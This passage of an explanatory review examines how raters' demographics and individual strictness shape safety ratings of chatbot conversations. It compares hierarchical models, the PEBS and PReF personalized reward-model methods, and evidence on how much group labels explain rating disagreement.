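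The third phase contained more harmful conversations than the first. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 11 to 63 percent for South Asian raters but only from 7 to 13 percent for White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of color are more sensitive to harmful content. However, the first phase used both Indian and American raters while the third used only Americans, so the South Asian raters in the two phases probably differed. When the researchers measured harm by experts' severity ratings instead of by phase, South Asian raters' extra sensitivity was small and uncertain.

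The evidence of extra sensitivity was clearer for Indigenous raters. For Indigenous women, the estimate rose 33 points, from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, while for White women it rose 11 points. Part of this contrast comes from the Indigenous women's higher starting point. The coefficients imply that their estimate would have reached about 39 percent even if they had responded to severity as White women did.

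### Little shrinkage for the smallest combinations

The models shrank the effects of individual raters and conversations but hardly shrank the demographic effects. Homan and colleagues gave each demographic coefficient a weak prior centered on zero, rather than estimating how much groups vary, as the German reading study did. Estimates for small demographic combinations therefore stayed noisy.

For example, they report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" than White raters to call content unsafe. This figure is also an interaction term, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 15.71. There were only ten Indigenous raters, and the estimate is based on only some of them.

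The model contains a similar education term for each of six other racial groups. By a rough calculation, the seven estimates vary less than we would expect from their uncertainty alone. Empirical Bayes would therefore estimate almost no real variation between them and shrink the 3.12 nearly to 1.

For combinations with almost no data, the estimate came entirely from the prior. The term for South Asian raters in the second phase was 1.00, with an interval from 0.04 to 25.

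People with the same background also differed a great deal. Under the model, a White man one standard deviation stricter than usual would have a 29 percent chance of calling the typical conversation unsafe, while one who was one standard deviation more lenient would have a 2 percent chance. This gap is almost as wide as the one between South Asian and East Asian women.

### Reward models that pool across individuals

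Because people in the same group differ so much, recent work on reward models often pools across individuals instead of demographic groups. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) keeps one shared reward model and adds a line for each person that converts the model's scores into that person's ratings. The slope measures how much the person's ratings change with the model's score, and the offset measures how generously the person rates. The method shrinks each slope and offset toward the average across raters, without retraining the reward model.

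Raj tested shrinkage on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by people from 75 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting new ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrunken lines. Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6 percent compared with using one line for everyone. The reduction was 5.9 percent in a harder test on conversations left out of the fitting.

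The method beat complete pooling once a person had given five ratings, whereas separate lines needed about 20 to do as well as complete pooling. With about three ratings, the method did worse than complete pooling, so Raj recommends using the common line until a person has given five. Overall, shrinkage helped 71.9 percent of raters and hurt 28.1 percent.

Shrinkage can make an unusual rater look more typical. The published variances imply that R for a person's offset is about 0.5 after five ratings and 0.8 after 20. Someone who rates everything 20 points below average would on average appear only 10 points below after five ratings and 16 after 20. If people from underrepresented groups give fewer ratings, their estimates are pulled closer to the average. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when extreme views matter.

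Most of the gain came from adjusting for how generously each person rates; shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent. As long as a person's slope is positive, the line cannot change which of two answers scores higher for that person. PEBS therefore preserves differences in how strictly people rate, but someone who objects to a reply that most raters like still gets the majority's ranking.

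*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents PReF, a method that lets the rankings differ too. It builds each person's preferences from components shared by all users, so it only has to learn that person's weight for each component. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its AUC for predicting which of two answers the user would prefer was 10 to 15 percent higher than a single pooled model's. Training a separate model for each user worked poorly because each model could not learn from other users.

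### Should a group's judgment survive aggregation?

Aroyo and colleagues argue that developers should not assume differences between groups are biases to remove. They use demographic categories as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly, and those experiences can help people recognize dangers that others miss. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to image generators and calls demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints".

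The opposing argument is that demographic labels are little help in predicting how a particular person will rate something. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much of the disagreement about an item each label explains. Any single label explained at most 1.7 percent in DICES, and at most 2.6 and 6.2 percent in two other datasets. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

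Other studies found similar results. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics, and found that only gender had a statistically significant relationship with people's slopes or offsets. Gender explained 1.8 percent of the variation in offsets. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, gender and income explained only a limited part of the variation, but it also cites work that found systematic differences.

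*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels to differences between tweets, and the remaining 8 percent to demographics and unexplained error together. Even so, raters from Africa were much less likely than others to label a tweet sexist.

Group differences can matter even when these percentages are low. Suppose 45 percent of one group and 55 percent of an equally large group call a reply unsafe. Group membership explains only 1 percent of the variance in individual ratings, but the majority label differs between the groups. Averages over many items can also hide large differences on a few. In the lynching example, race would explain about 12 percent of the variance in ratings if there were equal numbers of Black and White raters. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that differences seem to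 be largest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts.

Analyzing one label at a time may also understate the combined effect of several. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that demographic and psychological traits interact to affect ratings of harm, as Homan and colleagues found for race and gender.

Wang and colleagues explain why demographic information can improve predictions of a group's average rating more than predictions of one person's rating. Suppose it corrects an error of 5 percentage points in the predicted chance of an "unsafe" rating. For one person, the expected squared error falls only from 0.2525 to 0.25, because the remaining error comes from individual variation. For the average of 100 people, that variation mostly cancels out, and the expected squared error halves from 0.005 to 0.0025.

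They tested this by asking language models to predict ratings with and without the rater's demographic profile. When they included the profile, they also asked the models to reason about how the text might affect someone with that background. The table gives averages over several models and the three datasets.

| What the model predicted | Prompted, no profile | Prompted, profile | Trained, no profile | Trained, profile |
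|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating (balanced accuracy) | 58.7% | 58.8% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| A group's average (squared error) | 0.263 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.181 |
| All raters' average (squared error) | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.075 |

Better averages do not prove that the models could predict what each group would object to. Without profiles, the models tended to overestimate agreement. They predicted that 37 percent of the items would offend fewer than a tenth of people, but only 17 percent did. With profiles and reasoning, the predicted share fell to 26 percent. The best version beat chance by less than 4 percentage points at identifying which items a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently.

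Wang and colleagues warn that such models may apply stereotypes to people they do not fit, and may repeat those stereotypes in their written reasoning. This objection is strongest when a developer uses a group label to guess one user's opinion, and weaker when a developer reports how many raters in each group called a reply unsafe, since that requires no guess about anyone. For such reporting, Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from many backgrounds, recording their demographics and, if money is short, having each person rate fewer conversations so that more people can rate each one.

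A few of a user's own ratings are usually more informative about that user than a demographic label. In Raj's data, shrinking offsets toward separate averages for men and women would reduce the error of the estimated offset by less than 1 percent after five ratings. It would also make the estimated offsets of a man and a woman who gave identical ratings differ by about 1.4 points.
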